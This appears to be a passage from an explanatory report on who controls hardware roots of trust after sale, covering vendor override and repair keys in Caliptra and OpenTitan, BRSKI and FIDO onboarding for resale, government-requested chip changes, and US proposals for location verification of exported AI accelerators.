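### How far an owner's own certificates help

An owner can check a chip against the vendor's certificate once, on arrival, and rely on its own certificate afterwards. In OpenTitan's procedure, the owner imports the vendor's certificates into its own registry, takes ownership of the chip and verifies the chip's certificates. The owner then signs a new certificate with its own certificate authority and installs it. The chip can then answer attestation requests with a certificate chain that starts from the owner's authority.

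The owner should record which factory identity corresponds to each of its own certificates. If the vendor revokes a factory certificate, the owner can then find the affected chip and decide whether to keep using it. Without this record, the owner might keep trusting a chip whose secret has leaked.

Caliptra owners can certify the factory identity, the local identity or the identity of the chip's first firmware. The chip doesn't produce a standard certificate request for the last two, so owners have to build their own process for certifying them. No general service exists for revoking local identities. An owner can revoke a certificate further up the chain, which may affect other chips too, or keep an allowlist of accepted identities and delete the entry for a chip it no longer trusts.

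The protection depends on which identity the owner puts on its allowlist:

| Threat | Allowlist of factory identities | Allowlist of local identities with fresh field entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor certifies a fake chip with a new key | Rejects the fake | Rejects the fake |
| Someone has a copy of the device secret | Accepts the impostor, which has the same private key as the real chip | Rejects the impostor |
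| The vendor revokes the chip's certificate | The owner can go on accepting the chip | The owner can go on accepting the chip |
| The hardware is dishonest | No protection | No protection |

Operators with new Caliptra chips should program the field entropy before they build the allowlist. An allowlist that contains only factory identities will detect a fake certificate, but it won't detect someone using a retained copy of a factory secret.

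An owner's certificates also prove little to people who don't trust the owner. A cloud operator with its own certificate authority could certify a fake server as easily as the vendor could. Its confidential-computing customers therefore need a certificate from someone else, which for most chips on the open market means the vendor.

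## Keys the vendor keeps for recovery, repair, debugging and resale

If an owner loses their keys or a chip breaks, the vendor needs a way past the owner's protections to recover or repair the chip. The vendor usually builds one in and keeps the key, which it could also use to remove an owner who still has their own keys.

### What the vendor override does

In the Open Compute Project's transfer scheme, the vendor override is a command called DOT_OVERRIDE, after Device Ownership Transfer. It works in three steps:

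1. Somebody asks the chip for a vendor challenge, and the chip returns a random number.
2. The vendor signs the number with its private override key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the vendor built into the root of trust. If the signature is valid, the chip removes the owner's keys and returns to the Uninitialized state.

The vendor's challenge is always random, even if the owner chose a fixed one for its own unlock command, so the vendor has to sign separately for each chip. After an override, anyone can install the next owner's keys. Hillier and Zhang want the minimum firmware version to return to the vendor's baseline whenever ownership changes, so the chip may also accept old firmware that the previous owner ruled out.

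Hillier and Zhang give two reasons for the override: owners will send chips back for repair with their keys still installed, and some will accidentally lock themselves out of their own chips. Hillier and Zhang intend the command only for returns and repairs, but the chip checks only the signature and cannot detect whether it is on a repair bench or in a working server. In IBM's model of ownership, the vendor would have a right of return that the reversibility flag couldn't turn off.

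Hillier and Zhang suggest that vendors could let an owner disable the override when installing its lock authorization key (LAK). The owner would then bear the cost of any chip it couldn't unlock. Vendors may decline to offer this option. The specification's lock and disable commands have no field for it, so a vendor that offers it has to add one.

Disabling the override is probably worthwhile for a data centre with a thousand network adapters and well-guarded keys. The data centre might have to scrap a few adapters, but someone who obtained the vendor's key could not release the rest. An owner without reliable key storage may be better off keeping the override.

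### Forcing an override on a Caliptra chip

Caliptra's reference version is stricter. According to CHIPS Alliance, the boot ROM accepts the override only in recovery mode, which the chip enters when the fuse count is odd but the stored record of the owner's keys is missing or damaged. The vendor must sign the challenge twice, once with a conventional algorithm and once with one designed to resist quantum computers. The chip then burns one fuse and restarts without an owner.

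This seems to protect an owner only while its record is intact. The record is in external flash memory, which CHIPS Alliance does not assume to be secure, and anyone who can erase every copy can put the chip into recovery mode. An honest repairer would also have to erase every copy to help an owner that had lost its LAK's private key but still had an intact record.

A forced override therefore requires both the vendor's key and the ability to erase the record. The key alone does nothing, because a chip with a good record rejects the command. Erasing the record without the key causes an outage, which the owner can end by restoring a backup.

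The vendor already has the key but still needs access to the flash. It could get this through physical access to the server or by controlling the baseboard management controller, if that controller can write to the flash. CHIPS Alliance describes the management controller as holding the vendor's private keys, but the controller could instead forward the challenge to the vendor and relay the signatures back. A vendor with remote control of the management controller might then be able to perform an override without physical access to the server.

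The table shows what an owner might see if an attacker with the vendor's key did this to a chip that the owner had locked once:

| Stage | Fuse count | Keys on the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | 1 | The owner's code authentication key (CAK) and LAK |
| The attacker erases the record and restarts the chip | 1 | None; the chip is in recovery mode |
| The attacker sends the override | 2 | None; the chip is Uninitialized |
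| The attacker installs the owner's CAK with a different LAK, then locks the chip | 3 | The owner's CAK and the attacker's LAK |

The last step is possible because the CAK is a public key and an Uninitialized chip accepts its first keys without a signature. The chip would again be Locked and run the owner's usual firmware, and Caliptra's certificate would show the usual hash of the owner's CAK. However, the attacker rather than the owner could later unlock the chip.

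The LAK and the fuse count would still differ. The fuse count is better evidence because nobody can turn it back, but it helps only an owner who recorded it after locking the chip and can still read it. Vendors need not include the count in the chip's status report, and a compromised management controller could alter a report that the chip doesn't sign. Buyers should ask for signed attestation data that includes both the count and the LAK. They should also investigate any chip that enters recovery mode unexpectedly, even if it works normally afterwards.

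The CHIPS Alliance command summary lists another command, DOT_RECOVERY_REQUEST, which creates a new owner record after the chip matches the vendor's public keys to a hash in the fuses. This command burns no fuse, so it might not change the count. The summary doesn't make clear whose keys go into the new record, or whether the vendor has to sign anything. If the vendor can choose the keys, the owner could detect the change only by checking the keys in the new record.

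Ordinary programming mistakes could also undermine these rules. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers confirmed nine previously unknown security-relevant bugs in the ROM and protocol code of Caliptra's second microcontroller and three in OpenTitan's ROM_EXT. Details are being withheld until fixes are ready.

### Who can turn the override off

Caliptra checks the override key against the vendor recovery hash, a 48-byte value in the fuses. If the value is all zeros, the reference ROM treats the key as never installed and refuses every override. CHIPS Alliance describes the override on such a chip as "permanently disabled".

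The company that builds Caliptra into its chip decides whether to include the hash. In its guide for those companies, CHIPS Alliance says they can leave it out if they don't need this kind of recovery. The reference design gives the eventual owner no command to change that decision.

An all-zero hash turns the override off permanently only if the vendor also locks the group of fuses that holds the hash. Unprogrammed fuses also read as zeros, so an all-zero hash could be one that nobody has written yet. If the vendor leaves the group unlocked, somebody who can program the fuses could install a hash later and turn the override on. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* assigns this group to the production stage, after the main manufacturing stage, and explains that writing a digest to a group locks it against further changes.

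A buyer can't easily check either fact. Hillier and Zhang's list of recommended attestation data covers the owner's keys, the ownership state and the firmware, but not the override. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses*, a reference list of the fuse fields the ROM reads, omits the recovery hash.

A buyer could run a partial test on a spare chip by putting it into recovery mode and requesting an override challenge with the vendor's public keys. If the chip returns a challenge, the override is on. If it doesn't, the override may be off, or the chip may contain the hash of a different key, so the buyer would still need the vendor's written confirmation that the hash is blank and the fuses are locked.

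The reference design has room for a single recovery hash, so a vendor whose key is stolen can't replace it on chips already sold. CHIPS Alliance lists theft of this key among the threats the design doesn't protect against, and suggests extra slots for companies that want to be able to replace the key. The format also lets a company use one key pair for recovery, debugging and ownership, which would give anyone who stole the key all three powers. CHIPS Alliance doesn't recommend sharing a key pair in this way.

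A customer that commissions its own chip could ask for the chip to contain the hash of the customer's recovery key instead of the vendor's. This would remove the vendor's override, but if the chip were resold, the first owner could take it back from any later owner.

A vendor could disable the override by accident. CHIPS Alliance notes that the reference ROM currently hashes the key in a different byte order from the documented format. If a vendor burned the hash into the fuses in the wrong byte order, the chip would reject the real key, and the vendor could not change the fuses or the ROM to fix this.

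### OpenTitan's Recovery state

An OpenTitan chip with no intact copy of its owner block enters the Recovery state and cannot accept a new owner. According to OpenTitan, only a party called "sku_creator" can repair it. The term appears to mean the company responsible for the product line, which is usually the vendor. The recovery key exists for this repair.

With Caliptra, an owner in this position can restore a backup of its record without the vendor. OpenTitan makes the position harder to get into, because it keeps both copies of the record in the chip's own flash rather than in external memory, and ROM_EXT makes the current copy read-only before the owner's firmware starts. A hardware fault or a physical attack is therefore a more likely cause than malicious software on the server.

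The Recovery state gives the vendor little extra power over a working chip, because the reference code already accepts the recovery key on a locked chip in Open mode. The bigger risk is that the vendor might refuse to help or no longer exist, leaving the owner with a chip it couldn't use or sell.

### Debugging and return for repair

A vendor may need to inspect a faulty chip while it runs. Engineers do this through JTAG, a standard debug port that can let them pause a processor, read its memory and change its instructions. Someone with full access to the port could bypass the owner's key without removing it, so both Caliptra and OpenTitan restrict JTAG on production chips.

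Caliptra has a debug mode for chips in production. To enter it, an engineer must sign with a private key that matches one of up to eight hashes in the fuses. Each key can open a different level of access. CHIPS Alliance tells vendors to burn and lock the hashes during manufacturing, so a later owner cannot replace the vendor's debug keys with its own. The buyer should ask who holds each private key and whether the server connects the debug port to anything an attacker could reach over the network.

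Both designs also have a state for chips that customers return for repair, called RMA (return merchandise authorisation). A secret token opens it:

| | Caliptra | OpenTitan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the factory installs the token | During the first tests of the chip | During provisioning |
| What the state opens | Both of Caliptra's processors and the factory test circuits | Debugging, factory test functions and direct access to flash |
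| What the chip erases first | CHIPS Alliance's guide mentions nothing | All of the owner's flash, including its code |
| Can the chip go back to production? | No | No |

The party that provisions the chip sets the token, so in most cases the vendor can open the repair state without the owner's key. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the hardware erases the owner's flash and verifies the erasure before it allows the change to the repair state. This protects owners who send back a broken chip they cannot wipe. Owners of Caliptra chips should assume that they have to remove their own data, because CHIPS Alliance mentions erasing the secrets in the fuses only for Scrap, the end-of-life state.

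OpenTitan's tokens can be different for each chip, so a leaked token need not unlock other chips. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the chip allows at most 24 state changes and attempts in total, so an attacker can't guess the token by trial and error.

Moving a chip into the repair state, RMA, permanently changes its one-time programmable memory, whereas changes of ownership are recorded in flash and can be reversed, according to a copy of OpenTitan's documentation in the repository of Open Se Cura, another open-source project. A vendor that opened an owner's chip this way could not undo the change before returning it. The vendor can use RMA to find out what went wrong, but has to send the customer a different chip.

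Attestation would also reveal the change on an OpenTitan chip, because the chip's keys depend on its life-cycle stage and debug mode. A chip in RMA therefore gets a new identity that doesn't match its certificate and new sealing keys that can't decrypt the owner's old data. For Caliptra, a buyer should ask whether the attestation data includes the life-cycle state and any debug access, because Hillier and Zhang's recommended list includes neither.

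An owner who never wants the vendor to have repair access can ask for OpenTitan chips in the PROD_END state, which cannot move to the RMA state used for repair. The factory has to put them in PROD_END, and the owner gives up the chance of having a failed chip diagnosed. Moving a Caliptra chip to the Scrap state requires no token, so an owner who can reach the debug port can destroy the chip's secrets without the vendor's help. Scrapping suits a data centre that plans to shred its old hardware but not one that plans to sell it.

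### BRSKI: resale with the manufacturer's approval

The keys described so far control a chip's firmware and internal state. Onboarding protocols control which organisation's network and management software a new device will accept. They can transfer a device to a new owner while it still runs only its manufacturer's firmware. Resale poses the same problem for these protocols, and two of them solve it in opposite ways.

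Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, describe a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, RFC 8995, intended mainly for equipment such as routers. A new device joins its owner's network as follows:

1. The device signs a request that contains a fresh random number and sends it to the buyer's registrar, the server that admits devices to the network.
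2. The registrar forwards the request to a signing service that the manufacturer runs or authorises.
3. If the service approves, it signs a voucher that identifies the registrar as the one to trust.
4. The device checks the voucher against a key that the manufacturer built in, then stores the buyer's root certificate.

The same steps apply after a resale and a factory reset, so the second owner also needs the manufacturer's approval. Pritikin and colleagues state that resale is possible only if the manufacturer is willing to authorise it.

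They expect many manufacturers to approve every request without checking who owns the device. The service would only log each voucher, and a buyer whose brand-new router already had an entry would know something was wrong. But a manufacturer could refuse if someone had reported the device stolen, if the owner hadn't paid for support, or if the manufacturer didn't recognise the sale or had sold the device for use in another region. A false theft report could therefore shut out a legitimate owner.

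Pritikin and colleagues argue that vouchers would be ineffective for enforcing licence terms, because a device needs one only when it joins a network and keeps working without one afterwards. This is reassuring for a first owner whose equipment is already in service, but much less so for a second-hand buyer, who needs the voucher before the device is of any use.

The authors' first suggestion for avoiding interference is "not to buy the product". They also describe several technical remedies:

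- **Vouchers collected in advance.** A voucher without the random number may never expire, so an owner can store one for later use. A former owner who keeps such a voucher could also use it to reclaim the device after a reset, although the log would show that the voucher existed. For a resale, the seller could get a voucher tied to a key pair made for that one device and hand both to the buyer, who would have to trust the seller not to keep a copy of the private key.
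- **A different signer.** The manufacturer could let owners add or replace the key that checks vouchers. The seller or a dealer could then approve the next owner. Pritikin and colleagues leave the details to future work, and factory resets are a difficulty. A full reset would restore the manufacturer's key, while a lighter one might leave the seller's credentials on the device.
- **Manual enrolment.** For the professionally managed networks that the standard mainly serves, manufacturers must provide at least one method that works without any of their servers. A technician might, for example, connect a cable to the device and enter the settings by hand.

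An owner could also overwrite the manufacturer's key permanently, so that no reset would bring it back. If the owner then lost its own key, the manufacturer might be unable to help. The owner of a Caliptra chip runs a similar risk if the vendor supplied the chip without an override.

### FIDO Device Onboard: each owner signs to the next

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, takes the opposite approach in FIDO Device Onboard 2.0. Each device has an ownership voucher, a chain of signatures that grows with each sale. During manufacturing, the device stores a hash of the public key at the start of the chain. The manufacturer signs the device over to the first buyer's public key, that buyer signs it over to the next, and so on. The device can stay switched off in its box during these sales.

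When the last buyer installs the device, it asks a rendezvous server for its owner's network address. The owner presents the voucher and proves it holds the private key for the last entry. The device follows the signatures back to the key whose hash it stored, and the owner checks the device's attestation. The owner then replaces all the device's onboarding keys and identifiers, except the attestation key, so a later sale can start a new chain without the manufacturer.

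The manufacturer has the most power before the device is first installed. It can refuse to give the buyer a voucher. It could also, in principle, sign the same device over to two buyers, since each chain would look valid on its own and the device would accept whichever buyer installed it first. Any later seller could do the same with a device still in its box. Once the owner has replaced the keys, the manufacturer's old key no longer works for onboarding.

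An owner could also depend on the manufacturer if the manufacturer ran the only rendezvous server. The FIDO Alliance therefore requires every device to try a standard local address, rvserver.local, so an owner can run its own server on a closed network.

### If the vendor refuses to help or closes

The table shows what happens under each scheme if the vendor stops cooperating:

| Scheme | Devices already in use | Resale | What the owner loses |
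| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caliptra | Keep running firmware that both parties have signed | The seller can unlock the chip | The override, so a chip whose LAK private key is lost stays locked |
| OpenTitan | Keep running, and accept new firmware from the owner | The seller can unlock the chip | Any chip that enters the Recovery state |
| BRSKI | Keep running | The buyer needs a stored voucher, another signer or manual enrolment | New vouchers from the manufacturer |
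| FIDO Device Onboard | Keep running | The seller can sign a voucher | Any new device for which the manufacturer never supplied a voucher |

Pritikin and colleagues recommend that manufacturers place their voucher-signing keys in escrow, so that another company can take over the service if the manufacturer fails. A chip vendor could do the same with its override key. Owners with locked or damaged chips could then still get help, but a third party would hold a key that could remove any owner. If no agreement covers the key, it could pass to whoever buys the failed vendor's assets. A buyer that wants the override only for emergencies should settle in the purchase contract what happens to the key if the vendor closes, including whether the vendor must destroy it.

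## Changes that governments have obtained in vendors' chips

Ordinary buyers can write terms about override keys into a contract, but they usually have to accept the chip as the vendor designed it. Governments have sometimes obtained a different chip. Some wanted the chip to run less of the vendor's code, or wanted a domestic company to replace the vendor. The United States is now considering the reverse for AI chips, a control that stays with the chip after an export sale. In each case, what someone has shown a chip can do is separate from what the law lets a government demand and from what one side only suspects.

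### The switch in Intel's management engine

Nearly all traffic between an Intel processor and other devices passes through the chipset, so the management engine inside the chipset can reach almost all the data on the machine. Owners who distrust the engine can't remove it, because it starts the main processor and manages the processor's power. In August 2017, researchers at Positive Technologies announced a way to turn most of the engine off, as The Register reported in *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017).

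The switch is a single bit in the chipset's settings. The researchers found it in files from the software that Intel gives to motherboard makers, beside the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". High Assurance Platform was a trusted-computing programme linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* traces what the engine does when the bit is on:

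1. The engine's ROM checks Intel's signature on the firmware and loads a small module called RBE.
2. RBE checks the engine's kernel, a system library and a start-up module called BUP. The kernel then starts BUP.
3. BUP sets up the clocks and Boot Guard, and waits for the UEFI firmware to report that the main memory is ready.
4. Normally, BUP would now start the engine's other programs. With the bit on, it waits in a loop until the machine restarts or shuts down.

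Intel's ROM, RBE, kernel, library and BUP therefore still run. The switch protects an owner from flaws in the rest of the code, but not from flaws in these components.

The evidence that the switch works is good. The engine stopped responding to the operating system, and the machine still ran after the researchers had deleted modules that the engine normally needs. They found no code that would let the engine leave this mode, but they couldn't read the ROM and relied on what they took to be a near-copy in pre-release firmware. They also found that the switch changes a Boot Guard setting, but couldn't work out what the setting does.

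Intel confirmed the connection with the High Assurance Platform programme. It told Positive Technologies that equipment manufacturers had requested the change "in support of their customer's evaluation" of the programme, but it did not name the customer. It also said that the switch had gone through only limited testing and was not an officially supported configuration.

The government customer got a chip that runs less of Intel's code, but no key of its own. Intel still signs the code that runs, and will keep doing so after the machine is sold. Pearson (2017), a developer at Raptor Engineering, objected on a firmware mailing list that the engine was "limited but NOT disabled" and that attackers could still exploit what remained. Anyone who can write to the right part of the motherboard's flash can turn the switch on without a signature from Intel, at some risk of damaging the computer. A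 later owner can turn it off the same way, so a second-hand buyer who wants it on should check.

### Hygon's licensed processors

China's arrangement with AMD went much further, because it let a Chinese company sell the processors as its own. In 2016, AMD and a Chinese partner, THATIC, set up two joint ventures, HMC (51% owned by AMD) and Hygon (30%). According to AnandTech's *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*, HMC worked with AMD on the design and with GlobalFoundries on manufacturing, while Hygon did further design work and packaged and sold the chips.

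AMD earned $293 million from the licence, plus royalties, and the terms allowed Hygon to sell only in China (Feldman, 2018, *China Begins Domestic Production of AMD Server CPUs*). Early reports described the processors, called Dhyana, as essentially identical to AMD's EPYC, apart from the vendor's name and the family number stored in them.

AnandTech found larger differences when it tested an 8-core chip and a pair of 32-core chips. According to DV Hardware's *Chinese Hygon Dhyana x86 processors get tested (AMD Zen based)*, Hygon's versions had different cryptographic engines, better suited to the Chinese standards for public-key cryptography (SM2), hashing (SM3) and encryption (SM4). Whole-number calculations ran at about the same speed as on AMD's first Zen processors, but floating-point calculations were much slower. The random number generator was also slower, and its output was of lower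 quality. Software may use those numbers to make keys, so this is a drawback in a chip meant to give China more control over its security.

The tests show which cryptography the chip offers to software, but not whose key it uses to check its own firmware. In AMD's EPYC processors, that key is AMD's. If Hygon replaced it with its own, Hygon took over AMD's power to change the chip after sale. If AMD's key remained, Hygon's customers would still need AMD to sign firmware corrections, and the US government could stop AMD from supplying them. Either way, a Chinese company that bought a Hygon server would not own its root of trust, because Hygon or AMD would still hold the key.

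AMD kept much of the design knowledge. According to AnandTech, it licensed one core design and the layout of the chip around it, but not the x86 instruction set as a whole. Hygon therefore had no claim on AMD's later cores. PC Gamer's *China starts building x86 processors based on AMD's Zen architecture* reports that AMD officially didn't sell its partners its final blueprints.

In 2019, the US government added the joint venture to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Alcorn reported in *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List* that this would cut the venture off from US technology. DV Hardware, summarising AnandTech, called the project "essentially dead", but Hygon itself continued to sell server processors and listed its shares in Shanghai in 2022.

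The export restriction gave the US government legal power to end AMD's help, but not to take back a design that AMD had already handed over, as one of Alcorn's readers pointed out. Nothing in these accounts suggests that AMD or the US government could turn off the processors Hygon had already sold.

### Jintide, a processor with a monitor beside it

Montage Technology, a chip company in Shanghai, put Intel cores and Chinese monitoring hardware in a single package for its Jintide server processors. Intel gave its partners no access to the design of the cores, according to Alcorn, so Jintide is a way to check a vendor's chip without owning it.

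A monitor of this kind doesn't need the vendor's design files. It can record the cores' inputs and outputs, repeat some of the work on a separate processor and compare the results. This could catch a core that executed an instruction wrongly or sent data somewhere it shouldn't. Unlike inspection under a microscope, monitoring can continue throughout the chip's life.

Some backdoors would be hard to catch this way. A request for a random number has no correct answer to compare with, so a core that returned predictable numbers could pass. A backdoor that waits for a secret trigger would also look normal until somebody used the trigger. A monitor outside the cores can't detect everything that happens inside them.

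No independent test of Jintide's monitoring appears to be public, so Montage's claim that it works is unproven. Intel would have the same powers over its cores as in any other Intel processor, including the power to sign microcode. The buyer also has to trust Montage, whose hardware can observe the processor's work.

### China's questions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator, quoted by TRT World, gave as its reasons that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

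The first ground was true. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) had reported in May that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, was planning a law to verify the location of AI chips after their sale. The second ground was an allegation, and the regulator did not name the experts in its statement or publish evidence that anyone had tracked or disabled an H20.

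The regulator had clear legal power to ask. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and ordered Nvidia to submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Within two weeks, though, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance may have helped Chinese chipmakers win orders.

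Nvidia denied the allegation, telling a Chinese newspaper that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a means of remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also opposed any law that would require such features. It wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and noted that medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars contain Nvidia chips.

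No public evidence contradicts Nvidia's denial. But a Chinese buyer has no good way to confirm it, because the buyer can't compare the silicon with Nvidia's design files and Nvidia publishes no way for buyers to install their own firmware key in its accelerators. Even if the H20 shipped without a remote shutdown, a buyer would have to consider what firmware Nvidia might sign later, perhaps under orders from its own government. Refusing firmware updates would guard against that, but the buyer would also miss the security fixes.

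### What the US proposals would require

Smugglers have moved restricted chips into China, and the exporting government often can't tell where a chip went after its first sale. By December 2025, the Department of Justice had brought criminal cases over alleged attempts to smuggle more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

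The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced on May 15, 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

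Under the Chip Security Act, the mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and it has to work only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible when the law passes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about four options, any one of which would be enough. The Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, also objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which would give a smuggler time to move the chips.

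The law could also cover second-hand sales. The committee's text applies to chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", so a sale from one Malaysian data centre to another might require a working mechanism.

The industry has given conflicting answers about whether this is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

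As of early December 2026, the bill was close to passing but was not law. It is one of three chip bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). His was the last approval the package needed from congressional leaders, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Another of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The ban would not require any feature in the chip.

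### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has software that could meet part of the proposed requirement. It confirmed in December 2025 that it had built a way to estimate a chip's location from the time the chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. The method works because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

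distance = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometres

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Indirect cable routes and equipment delays also make the estimate less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

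Timing alone doesn't show which chip replied, so Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence product also uses attestation. The chip's certificates lead back to Nvidia's root of trust, and an Nvidia service determines whether the chip passes. Nvidia says in its introduction to the service that these checks run daily or on request.

The location check relies on control that the vendor keeps after a sale. The chip's factory identity survives the sale, so Nvidia could recognise the chip under a new owner. The check also depends on the factory's secrets staying secret, because someone with a copy of a chip's signing key could answer it from Singapore while the chip itself ran in China.

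The owner still controls whether the chip reports, because the owner installs the reporting program and can remove it. The program's source code is public, and according to Nvidia it only reads data and can't change the machine's configuration. Nvidia announced the product in December 2025 as an opt-in service and repeated that its chips contain no tracking hardware or kill switches.

A year later, on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress the next day. The tool then covered more than 100,000 accelerators and other data-centre GPUs. Its records help customers show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export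 compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

The announcement required no change to the chips. Nvidia had already put an identity in each one, so it could make an optional service compulsory by making it a condition of doing business. Nvidia hasn't said what it will do if a provider refuses. If it has no way to disable the chips, as it maintains, its leverage is presumably over future sales and support. A smuggler who never buys from Nvidia directly has little to lose by not installing the software, though auditors could still use a missing report to decide where to look.

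Fleet Intelligence can monitor chips from the Hopper generation, but it can verify the identity only of chips from the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This gap matters for China because the H20 is a Hopper chip, and so is the H200, which the US government still allows into China case by case. The limit seems to lie in Nvidia's service, not the hardware, because Intel runs a separate service that supports attestation of the H100, another Hopper chip.

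The table compares the methods that the US government might use. It includes remote shutdown because China raised it, although remote shutdown is not among the options reported for the Chip Security Act.

| Method | Does it use a power that survives a transfer of ownership? | Can the owner prevent it? | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections of the data centre | No, it relies on access to the building | Yes, by refusing entry, with legal or commercial consequences | An option in the bill; Nvidia already checks some customers' sites |
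| A company's written statement about its chips | No | Yes, by refusing to make one | An option in the bill |
| Fleet Intelligence | Yes, the chip's factory identity and Nvidia's certificates | Yes, by removing the software | In use; Nvidia plans to require it for non-US neoclouds |
| Location signals built into vendor-signed firmware | Yes, the identity and the vendor's signing key | Only by keeping the chip off the network or refusing the firmware | Would fit the bill's wording; no public evidence that Nvidia has built it |
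| Remote shutdown | Yes, the vendor's signing key or a hidden feature | Possibly, by keeping the chip off the network | Alleged by China, denied by Nvidia |

The difference between the third and fourth methods is the important one for a buyer. Both could report the same location to the same auditors, but an owner can uninstall a program on its own server. If Nvidia moved the same function into firmware that only Nvidia can sign, every later owner would get it with the chip. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could build location checks without weakening the chip's security. Their assessment addresses the concern that hackers could use the checks as a backdoor, but not a foreign government's objection to a chip that reports to an American company.
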